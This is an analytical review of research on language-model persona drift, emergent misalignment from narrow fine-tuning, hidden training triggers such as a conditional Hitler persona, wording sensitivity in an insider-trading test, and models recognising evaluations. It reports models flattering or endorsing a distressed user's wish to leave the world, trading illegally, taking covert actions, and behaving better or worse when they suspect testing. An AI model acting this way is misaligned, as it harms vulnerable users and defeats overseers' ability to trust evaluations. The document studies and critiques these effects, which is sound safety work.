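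Any two groups of replies have a difference of means, so Lu and colleagues also checked whether this direction is a main way in which roles differ. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. In all three models, the direction with the most variation closely resembled the Assistant Axis, with roles such as evaluator and consultant at one end and bard or ghost at the other. The default Assistant was near one extreme of this direction but nearer the middle of the others.

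These persona directions accounted for only 19–34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. Much of the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

### Four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues then had another model play the user in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject, and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. The model under test received no system prompt.

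In coding and writing conversations, all three models drifted slightly but stayed within the Assistant's typical range. They drifted much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models close to the Assistant persona. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests for a particular literary voice moved them away from it.

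Lu and colleagues measured the effect of the latest message by fitting a regression on numerical representations of about 15,000 user messages for each model. The messages explained 53–77% of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the variance in how far the position had changed since the previous reply. They conclude that position depends mainly on the latest message and less on the model's previous position.

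The 10% figure is weak support for this conclusion. Suppose position depends only on the latest message, and consecutive messages are similar enough for consecutive positions to correlate at 0.8. The latest position would then explain (1 − 0.8)/2, or 10%, of the variance in the change. But a model that carried over much of its earlier position could produce the same correlation and the same 10%. A regression on both the latest message and the previous position would separate the two effects.

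The models' tone and behavior also changed in some of these contexts. In one conversation, a simulated user insisted that Qwen was conscious. Qwen hedged at first but later called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", even though the user had mentioned that relatives were worried. In another, Llama first said its purpose was to assist, then claimed a special bond with a distressed user, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

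In a larger test, Lu and colleagues gave the models a role and an unrelated question in the first turn, then a harmful request in the second. They combined 2,750 first turns with 440 requests. The first reply's distance from the Assistant end correlated moderately with the rate of harmful second replies (0.39–0.52), explaining about 15–27% of the variation. First replies near the Assistant end were rarely followed by harmful ones. Further away, the rate also depended on the character. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

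### What steering shows about cause

A model's position on the axis and its behavior could be correlated because the user's messages affect both. To test whether position affects behavior, Lu and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of the axis to the activations during text generation.

The researchers first gave models 50 professional roles, which the models normally play while still identifying as an AI, and steered them away from the Assistant persona. When asked for its name in the role of a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own, but with steering it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years' experience. Llama adopted human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma adopted mostly nonhuman ones. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style.

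Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to follow prompts that assign them a harmful character. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful replies in 65–89% of cases, compared with 0.5–4.5% when the models received the harmful question alone. With steering, the models usually still answered but gave harmless suggestions.

The researchers also developed a milder intervention called activation capping, which acts only when a reply falls below a chosen position τ on the axis:

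h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the vector of activations at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and h·v is the position along the axis. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the formula adds 3v, which moves the position to 5. If the position is already 6, the formula changes nothing.

In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers at once reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the combined score on four tests of ability. Anthropic's own summary reports roughly 50%. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using results from these same kinds of test, so both figures may be somewhat optimistic. They also replayed the worrying conversations with the same user messages and capping on. Qwen then responded more cautiously to the claims about consciousness, and Llama recognised the user's distress.

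These experiments are good evidence that activity along the axis affects the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that drift along it caused the original harmful replies. Pushing a model towards its default behaviour might also prevent harmful replies that had another cause.

Steering also supports the idea that the Assistant originates in pre-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama and applied it to base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions in which the speaker was a therapist or consultant, and fewer in which the speaker had a religious purpose.

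### Where a model's conversations with itself end up

Removing the human user shows what happens when a model responds only to text like its own. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of a model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one in favour and one against. They converted each reply to a vector of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the remaining differences would mostly reflect the model and its style.

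The conversations started in a similar place and moved apart. Ko and Geiping conclude that each model has its own "basin", a region where its conversations tend to end. Their separation score for model A is

S(A) = d²(A,B) / W(A)

W(A) is the average squared distance of A's final replies from their centre. B is the model whose final replies are closest to A's, and d²(A,B) is the average squared distance between a final reply by A and one by B. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

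That threshold is too low. The average squared distance between two groups includes the spread within each group, so

d²(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + D²

where D is the distance between the two centres. Dividing by W(A) gives

S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A)

The score is therefore above 1 even if the two models' replies overlap completely, and it is exactly 2 if they also have the same spread. Four of the eight models scored below 2. A model can also score high because its neighbour's replies are widely spread. D² divided by the spread within each model would measure separation better.

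When Ko and Geiping removed the debating roles and just told both copies to discuss the topic, the conversations still separated by model. They also ran some of the debates with three random seeds, the numbers that determine how the software samples, and the conversations ended in similar regions each time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the comparison relies on two-dimensional plots that leave out much of the variation.

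Models that end in different regions also differ in manner. A language model scored them on several traits from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku scored 0.331 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.116 for Qwen 3.5. Grok scored lowest for agreement (0.123), while Nemotron scored high for both agreement (0.837) and intensity (0.843).

When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model talked with itself. Haiku moved least towards its partners, which began to comment on the conversation more often themselves. This agrees with Tian's finding that a model can take on the style of earlier replies, and that some models do this much more than others.

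The fact that each model has its own region is evidence that each has a stylistic signature that becomes clearer over a conversation. To show that one model has several modes, a study would have to find that the same model reaches different end states from different starting points. Ko and Geiping mention a 2026 study by Bricknell that reports this kind of result for DeepSeek-V3. Its end states form distinct clusters that can be predicted from the initial conversation.

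### Long coding sessions

Lu and colleagues found that coding conversations kept models close to the Assistant. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *ContextEcho*. They collected 57 long sessions from 29 users of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, a few of which involved writing or research.

At various points in a session, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model a question in the copy, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect later measurements. The main test used five personal questions, including one about the model's favourite programming language. A Claude model scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 meant that it sounded fully like a standard assistant, for example by saying that it had no personal preferences, and 0 meant that it plainly stated a preference.

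For comparison, Ding and colleagues replaced the session with meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

One study tested 23 models on a session with 9,643 agent steps. The gap was at least 0.30 points in 17 of them, and averaged 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On five factual questions, such as the capital of France, 21 of the 22 models tested showed no gap, so the session hadn't made answers worse in general.

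The table shows how early the gap appeared in four Claude models. Each value comes from 25 answers per condition and has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 to 0.5.

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.68 | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| 5 | +0.44 | +0.04 | +0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | +0.64 | +0.68 | +0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | +0.68 | +0.72 | +1.00 | −0.24 |
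| 1,000 | +0.92 | +1.00 | +1.08 | +0.12 |

Sonnet 4.5 answered differently after a single step, and across all 57 sessions the gap declined slightly over time, so "drift" is a misleading word for this pattern. The gap may have failed to grow partly because the models usually received a window of about 30,000 characters, which kept effects from earlier text from accumulating. But Ding and colleagues also found no clear growth when they supplied the whole session. Compaction, which replaces older parts of a session with a summary, also made little difference.

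The effect doesn't depend on a particular history, because shuffled and unrelated sessions lowered the scores about as much. In the larger experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, answers after a real session scored 0.68 points lower than answers in a fresh chat, but only 0.20 points lower than answers after meaningless filler. Most of the drop therefore also occurred with filler.

The size of the gap depends on which model scores it. For Sonnet 5, the average gaps from five judge models ranged from −0.12 to +0.17, so it is unclear whether Sonnet 5 drifted at all relative to filler. The differences between models are more reliable, since all five judges scored larger gaps for Haiku and GPT-5.5 than for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Among models released later, the gap was +1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and +0.01 for GPT-6.

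Ding and colleagues measured style without a judge by asking for a single shell command with no introduction or formatting. After a real session, Sonnet 4.6's typical answer was about seven to nine times as long as after filler. The four older Claude models also broke the format more often, by 18 to 53 percentage points. Sonnet 4.6 showed no change when the prompt specified the exact output.

A short reminder inserted before the personal questions raised Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91, but the reminder supplied the desired answer by telling the model that it had no aesthetic preferences. An unrelated exchange about converting units raised the score to 2.00, so changing the most recent turns was enough to undo part of the effect.

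In the main comparison, the session shown to models from other companies was also written by another model. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that these models may have been adopting Claude's style rather than drifting from their own.

### Whether the two coding results conflict

Session length can't explain the disagreement between the studies, because several models changed within 25 steps. The choice of models can't explain it either, because Qwen 3 32B was in both studies and Ding and colleagues found a gap in all 57 sessions, averaging 0.47 points.

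The studies measured different moments, however. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while a model was answering a coding request, and such requests keep it near the Assistant end. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask a personal question. If the latest message strongly affects a model's position, the model could stay near the Assistant end during the coding and move away when the subject changed.

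The two papers also define the Assistant differently. The Assistant Axis separates a model's default manner from characters such as bards and ghosts. Ding and colleagues' scale separates answers that deny having preferences from answers that state them. A model that recommends Python for its quick feedback scores badly on that scale, even though it still sounds more like the default Assistant than like one of those characters.

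Ding and colleagues tested the connection by steering Qwen along the Assistant Axis after a coding session. This moved Qwen's activations back towards the Assistant end, but the score for its answers fell slightly, by 0.24 points. This suggests that the axis doesn't control whether Qwen denies having preferences. However, the test used only four steering strengths at a single layer, and Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. A stronger intervention might have had a different result.

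The results are therefore compatible, but Anthropic's statement that coding keeps models "firmly in Assistant territory" is too broad. It applies to a model's position on the axis during coding tasks, not to what the model will say about itself afterwards.

### Distinct modes or a continuous direction

The Assistant Axis seems to favour the gradual reading, because a position on an axis can take any value. In *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophy paper about which part of an AI system, if any, could count as a mind, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue that the axis also fits a small number of distinct personas. They suggest that the space of personas contains stable regions, or basins, that a model tends to enter and stay in. Small movements within a basin would be like changes of mood, while a move to another basin would be a change of character.

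They propose three basins: the Assistant, an "evil" persona known mainly from emergent misalignment, and "Aura", a persona that claims to be conscious. They distinguish these from roles a model plays more superficially. In work they cite by Berczi and Kim, the values a model expressed as Voldemort depended on how deeply it had taken on the character. A model that played Voldemort while remaining the helpful Assistant refused harmful requests, but a model in which the researchers had induced the character more deeply did not.

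Beckmann and Butlin also cite research by Gilg and colleagues on an internal direction that represents how much a model favours a task. Under the default Assistant, activity along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but it was high for phishing under the evil persona. This supports one part of the idea of a response mode, since character and values changed together.

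The evidence for boundaries between personas is much weaker. Beckmann and Butlin argue that the Assistant region is stable because a model leaves it only under pressure from the conversation. But a model without stable regions would also stay in one place if the user kept sending ordinary requests. Their case for Aura relies partly on Lu and colleagues' conversation about consciousness, in which Qwen moved away from the Assistant gradually. The small number of main directions in persona space isn't evidence of boundaries either, because points can be spread evenly over a space with few dimensions.

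Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on how a persona persists. When a model writes a token, it draws on stored results from its processing of earlier tokens. They took a conversation in which Qwen had become Aura and moved these stored results towards the Assistant, only in Qwen's own turns and without changing the text. The unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times it was asked who it was, while the edited model called itself a language model all ten times. On 12 other questions, the average score for Aura-like answers fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

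The experiment is preliminary and used one model, but it suggests that a persona can carry over from earlier turns rather than depend only on the latest message. This could sustain a persona through a conversation, with each reply leaving internal traces that make the next reply more likely to continue it.

A continuous direction and distinct modes could also exist together. Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change in the model's prior belief in a persona, which adds to the persona's log odds. On their account, equal steps along a continuous direction could still produce a sudden switch in behaviour, and steering should alter how many examples a model needs before it switches. Their equation predicted where the switch would occur in tests on five kinds of persona. This result has the same weakness as their main one, because it relies on averages.

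Individual replies from halfway along the axis would be better evidence of whether models drift gradually or switch between distinct modes. If they switch, few of those replies should mix the Assistant with another persona. Lu and colleagues' published trajectories average over as many as 100 conversations, which would make sudden switches at different turns look like a smooth decline. When they steered the models, they sorted the replies into a few categories, which could make a smooth change look like a switch.

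Beckmann and Butlin's ten-out-of-ten results fit the pattern that distinct modes would produce, but they come from only two conditions. Repeating the edit at several strengths would show whether Qwen alternates between "ghost in the machine" and "language model" or gives answers that combine the two. For now, the internal evidence strongly supports a direction that affects a model's persona, but only weakly supports separate personas with boundaries between them.

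## Misconduct tests under trigger contexts and rewording

The "evil" persona that Beckmann and Butlin describe comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault can lead to wider misconduct. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on code that contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

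Even in this early work, the amount of misconduct depended on the prompt. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional misalignment* that the share of misaligned (harmful, deceptive or extreme) answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. They then test whether common remedies remove the misconduct or only confine it to such prompts.

### Three remedies for emergent misalignment

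The remedies were to mix the bad training examples with harmless ones, to train the model on harmless examples afterwards, and to reword the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues tested the resulting models on eight open-ended questions from the original research, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each. They then repeated the questions in a context that shared a feature with the bad examples, such as their subject or layout.

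| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, context resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
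| Insecure code that the user requests for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

In the recipe experiment, every fish dish contained a poison and every other dish was harmless. The model answered the standard questions normally, but it gave some misaligned answers when a question mentioned fishing or the sea, even if the question had nothing to do with recipes.

Misconduct rates on the standard questions barely reflected how much insecure code the training data contained. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o's rate was below 0.4% on these questions, but it was 25.0% in a coding context. GPT-4.1's rate was below 2.1% on the standard questions and 43.3% in a coding context.

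Training on harmless conversations afterwards worked much better than mixing, leaving misconduct in 0.41% of answers with the coding context, compared with 22–43% in the mixtures. That 0.41% is about 10 of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs). Without the coding context, there were about a tenth as many. The difference between the two contexts is probably real, because the researchers found a similar pattern with other harmless examples and with the model DeepSeek-V3.1.

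The third remedy includes inoculation prompting. Developers add to the training examples an instruction that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. They hope the model will misbehave only when given that instruction, and that the behaviour won't spread to ordinary prompts as ChatGPT's goblin habit did.

Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an inoculation prompt. Up to 31% of the copies' answers were misaligned, depending on the system prompt in the test. Some harmless requests for honesty brought back the misconduct, but had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on copies trained on secure code.

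The triggers were hardest to predict in an experiment with a hidden Hitler persona. The training data combined 3,000 harmless examples with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in one distinctive format. Without inoculation, models using that format gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. With inoculation, the rate was at most 1% in seven of ten training runs, but nearly 100% when the researchers put the inoculation prompt back. The persona also returned under prompts with the opposite meaning and prompts that shared only a few words with the inoculation prompt. Under one similar prompt, the rate ranged from 0% to 90% between training runs. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and the persona returned only under very similar prompts.

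The rate of misaligned answers also depends on which model wrote the training answers. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When asked the eight standard questions with that prompt present, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself and 21.6% of the time if another model had written them.

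For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training data came from a reasoning model and included its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning gives the false answers a harmless explanation. But training on the reasoning model's answers without its reasoning also lowered the rate, to 6.3%, so most of the improvement must have another cause.

All these experiments used small-scale fine-tuning, but developers also use reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's reinforcement learning experiments, cited by Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%. In the same experiments, ordinary safety training removed the misconduct from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent, so chat-like tests alone can miss it.

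These results partly support the idea of response modes. A coding context brought out harmful advice and extreme views on many unrelated subjects, as it would if it triggered a bad persona. But as the share of insecure code in the training data rose, misconduct rose steadily only on some questions. On others, it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. The researchers trained extra copies of the model on three of the mixtures and ruled out noise as the cause. If training had only given more weight to one fixed persona, the rates on all the questions should have risen together.

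### Rewording an insider-trading scenario

Changing the prompt can also change the conduct of models that nobody has deliberately trained to misbehave. *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, from Aithos, a foundation that studies the reliability of AI decisions, describes a test of seven models using a scenario from earlier work by Scheurer and colleagues. The model acts as a trading agent for a company close to bankruptcy, receives an insider tip, and has to decide whether to break the law by trading on it.

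Aithos wrote 36 variants of the same dilemma, changing the names, wording, punctuation or formatting, or rewriting the whole text. It ran each variant 300 times on each model, at a temperature of 0.7, and counted how often the model broke the law.

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B consistently refused to trade on the tip. DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B were sensitive to the wording, and three of them went from 0% violations under one variant to 70–88% under another. Changes in wording and grammar had the largest effects.

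Even the company's name affected how often Llama broke the law. It did so in 43.0% of runs when it worked for "Meridian Partners", 53.0% for "Granite Capital", 77.3% for "WhiteStone Inc" and 88.3% for "Phoenix Asset Management". With 300 runs per name, each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points or less, so sampling noise can't explain the range.

Some of the other variants also changed relevant details of the scenario. In the original text, a colleague has heard of a surprise merger from "a reliable source". In a rewrite that Aithos gives as an example, the colleague has heard from "a contact" that a major acquisition will be announced the next day. The new tip is more urgent and its source sounds less certain, and either change could reasonably affect a decision. The company-name result is better evidence of sensitivity to irrelevant details, though it comes from one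 model.

The three stable models may also be more sensitive than they seem. Changing "Meridian Partners" to "Phoenix Asset Management" multiplied Llama's odds of breaking the law by ten:

(0.883 / 0.117) / (0.430 / 0.570) = 10.0

Suppose another model breaks the law in 0.01% of runs, and changing the company's name also multiplies its odds of doing so by ten. Its rate would rise to about 0.1%, but there would still be a 74% chance of seeing no violations in 300 runs. Aithos warns that consistent refusal in this scenario doesn't establish general robustness. But for a firm choosing a trading agent, a rate near zero under all 36 variants is much better than one that depends on the company's name.

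All four sensitive models broke the law more often with the original wording than on average across the variants. Aithos suggests that the original may contain subtle cues that rewording removed. Alternatively, the published scenario may have been in the models' training data, along with accounts of a model trading illegally, and the models may have imitated those accounts. The original wording would then be an unintended trigger, similar to those that Dubiński and colleagues created.

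### Fourteen models and 26 kinds of variation

An informal five-day project in July 2026 covered more models and more kinds of misconduct, and its results were much less consistent. It tested 14 models for honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A language model rewrote each test prompt in 26 ways, from adding typing errors or changing the formatting to changing the tone or framing.

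The authors expected larger models to be less sensitive to rewording, and they expected changes in tone or framing to have larger effects than typing errors. They found no clear trend of either kind. Most variations raised misconduct in some models or tests and lowered it in others.

The exception was hypothetical framing, which consistently increased sycophancy. The increase was smaller in more capable models, but a few weak Llama models account for much of that relationship. With 26 variations and three tests, about four of the 78 possible averages would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and the authors acknowledge the risk of picking out one striking result. This result is more plausible because earlier research found that hypothetical framing can get around models' safeguards. A hypothetical question also differs in meaning from a real one, so some change in the answers may be reasonable.

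The project used only two base prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy. A few prompts can't represent all the situations in which a model might lie or flatter, and an odd result may come from one unusual prompt. Each variation also had only four repeats, so two base prompts give eight answers. With eight answers and a true rate of 50%, the measured rate has a margin of error of about 35 percentage points.

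Many scores were also close to 0 or 1. A model that never lies under the original prompt can't lie less under a new one, so the test could only detect changes in one direction, and even those would be easy to miss. If rewording raised a model's rate of lying from 0% to 5%, eight answers would have only a 34% chance of including at least one lie.

The inconsistent results therefore don't show that rewording has little effect. In the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost all the models' scores by more than repeating the original prompt did. The evidence was weaker in the other two tests. Aithos measured one scenario precisely, while this project measured three kinds of misconduct roughly, so the large effects Aithos found could be real but limited to certain scenarios and models.

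### Signs that a prompt is a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions possible giveaways, including artificial data, inconsistent replies from software tools and obstacles that seem deliberate. These cues are part of the prompt condition, as is the wording.

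*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how often six OpenAI models, acting as coding agents, respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six respected them less often in the test, although one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gaps as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

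In 57.0–83.7% of the test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test. They incorrectly wrote the same in 4.6–23.5% of the real cases.

A model's interpretation of the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. According to Infobae, models respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting it, but in only 22.8% where they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the latter case, models may have ignored the warning because it looked like an attack, which would be sensible if they were right.

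In another experiment, Hsu and Arnesen told the models that they were being tested, which made no significant difference. Naming the test's correct aim improved the results substantially, and naming a wrong one made them substantially worse. This shows that beliefs about the aim can affect behaviour, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because telling a model that a test is about respecting warnings comes close to telling it to respect them. Kim and colleagues' frames had the same problem.

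The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, so some of the gap may come from differences between the situations. OpenAI notes that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models.

Models can also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. After training against this behaviour, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI warned that these figures might have been affected by the models recognising the tests. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* adds that the researchers established a causal link between recognising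 a test and taking fewer covert actions. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be limited to tests, though these figures don't show how much.

The two OpenAI studies are compatible if models try to do what they think a test rewards. The aim of an honesty test may be obvious, while a warning could be part of several different tests. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* supports this explanation with results from Qwen3-32B on a set of safety questions. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described the prompt as a test of instruction following than when it described the prompt as a test of its boundaries.

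Other research has found much smaller effects. Anthropic reported signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 but "only modest behavioral effects". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing statements about being in a test hardly changed the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

However, a model's unprompted remarks are an unreliable sign of whether it recognises a test. The same paper gives UK AI Security Institute figures for two Claude models. In 11.0% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it was in a test, and it identified tests 12.5% of the time when asked afterwards. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.3% unprompted and 45.5% when asked. A tester who relied on unprompted remarks would have concluded that recognition had become rarer.

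*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. More realistic tests may not completely solve this problem. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform, so a model could reasonably suspect a test even if the details are realistic.

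Telling a model that someone may be monitoring it is a related cue, though people monitor real use as well as tests. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten models had to follow a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy. Averaged over 32 values, rule-following differed between monitored and unmonitored conditions by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study in which only five of 25 models had a gap above 1%.

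### Telling the three explanations apart

When a model misbehaves under one prompt but not another, it may have learned a trigger in training, be sensitive to wording, or recognize that it is being tested. Each explanation predicts different results when a tester changes one thing at a time.

| Comparison | Learned trigger | Sensitivity to wording | Recognition of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, copy of the model without the suspect training | Difference disappears | Difference may remain | Difference may remain |
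| Many paraphrases of each prompt | Difference remains if the paraphrases keep the cue | Rates scatter and the difference mostly averages out | Difference remains if the paraphrases look equally like tests |
| Same dilemma and cue, fewer signs of a test | Difference remains | Rate may change in either direction | Difference shrinks or disappears |

The comparison with an otherwise identical copy of the model gives a simple estimate of the effect of a learned trigger:

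trigger effect = (T with cue − T without cue) − (C with cue − C without cue)

The trigger effect is the increase in the misconduct rate when the cue is present in the model with the suspect training, minus the same increase in the control copy. For GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for legitimate purposes, the estimate is about (7.1 − 0) − (0 − 0), or 7.1 percentage points, because copies trained on secure code stayed near zero with and without the cue. If the cue had raised the control copy's rate to 6%, the trigger effect would have been only about one point, and the cue's wording would have been the more likely cause of the rest.

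Given this control, a learned trigger best explains the results of Dubiński and colleagues. The trigger seems to depend partly on surface wording, since prompts with similar words but the opposite meaning brought back the Hitler persona.

In the insider-trading scenario, sensitivity to wording is the most likely explanation for the differences between company names. The higher violation rate under the original text could be a learned response to a published scenario. To check this, Aithos could write new scenarios with the same kind of dilemma and paraphrase each one many times. If the first versions lead to no more violations on average than their paraphrases, familiarity with the published text would become a more likely explanation for the higher rate.

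A model's recognition of a test is the hardest to isolate, because making a prompt look less like a test usually changes its format too. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) trained a classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether a prompt was a test or an ordinary request. When ordinary requests were rewritten in a test format, such as multiple choice, the classifier labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Retraining with format and context varied independently reduced this error to 7.2%.

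A misconduct test also needs to separate the effect of the prompt's format from the effect of signs that the situation is artificial. Testers can present the same dilemma in a test format and an everyday format, with and without those signs, using several wordings of each combination. If misconduct varies with the signs in both formats, the model's recognition that it is being tested is a good explanation. If misconduct varies with the format whether or not the signs are present, recognition is probably not the cause.

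Outside testers can vary a test's wording and the signs that it is a test, but usually only a developer has a copy of the model trained without the suspect data. Outsiders also rarely know which cues that data contains. A tester who didn't know about the poisonous fish recipes would have little reason to reword the standard questions to be about the sea.

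## Choosing and sampling prompt conditions to describe a model

Testers can't try every prompt, so their description of a model depends on which prompt conditions they sample. Researchers first studied this problem in tests of accuracy. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the spacing, separators, capitalization and numbering style of prompts for 53 tasks. They tried ten formats per task. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest gap for Llama-2-13B was 76 points. They recommended reporting the range of scores over plausible formats instead of a single score.

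Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of one version of Flan-T5 by 28% and raised that of a larger version by 46%. They argued that the way to summarize scores across wordings should depend on how the summary will be used. The developer of a general model needs to know how well it performs across many wordings, while someone building a single application can choose the best wording and report its score. Later researchers added worst-case scores and quantiles. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) instead estimates how often a model succeeds on each question across wordings, and keeps the whole distribution of these rates.

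### A procedure for sampling conditions

The same approach works for style and values. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model flatters people who ask for comments on their writing:

1. State the claim and the conditions it covers, such as requests in English through a chat app with three personality settings.
2. List the features that vary within those conditions, such as the personality, the stage of the conversation (first or tenth message) and the wording of the request (ten versions).
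3. Cross the features, so that every personality occurs with every stage and every wording. This gives 3 × 2 × 10 = 60 conditions.
4. Run each prompt several times. With 20 repeats, the tester collects 1,200 replies for each piece of writing.
5. Compare the differences between conditions with the differences between repeats.
6. Report the rate of flattery for each condition before any average.

A narrower claim about a model requires testing fewer prompt conditions. A company that always uses a model with the same system prompt, for example, doesn't need to test others. It still needs to test a sample of the messages its customers send, and to test again when it changes the model or the system prompt.

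Crossing features matters because they can have a joint effect. If a model flatters users only when it has a playful personality and the conversation is long, a tester who starts from the default and changes one feature at a time will miss it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, a 2026 audit of small models, tests each question under five variants, including a paraphrase and a change of format. This design can measure the effect of each change, but not the effect of a paraphrase in the new format.

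The number of replies needed for full crossing grows quickly. Adding two languages and four deployment contexts to the example would give 480 conditions and 9,600 replies. Drawing a random combination of features for each reply needs fewer replies. With 1,200, each personality would still occur about 100 times in each deployment context.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends running a small crossed pilot study of the features that vary in real use, then spending most of the budget on those that caused the most variation. Messing also separates conditions the tester wants to study individually from those that represent a wider set. In the example, the tester would report each personality separately but treat differences between the ten wordings as measurement error, because the wordings represent all the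 other ways to make the same request. The wordings must keep the task, answer format and scoring the same. A different answer format may change what the test measures, so it belongs in the list as a separate feature.

### Separating repeat noise from condition effects

Suppose a model flatters users in 30% of replies under each of ten conditions, and a tester samples 20 replies per condition. The measured rates will have a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. The highest and lowest rates will typically differ by about 30 points, even though the conditions have no effect.

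To estimate the real differences, the tester can subtract the noise:

variance between conditions = variance of the measured rates − variance between repeats / number of repeats

If the measured rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the variance between conditions is about 0.0225 − 0.0105 = 0.012, so the real standard deviation is about 11 points.

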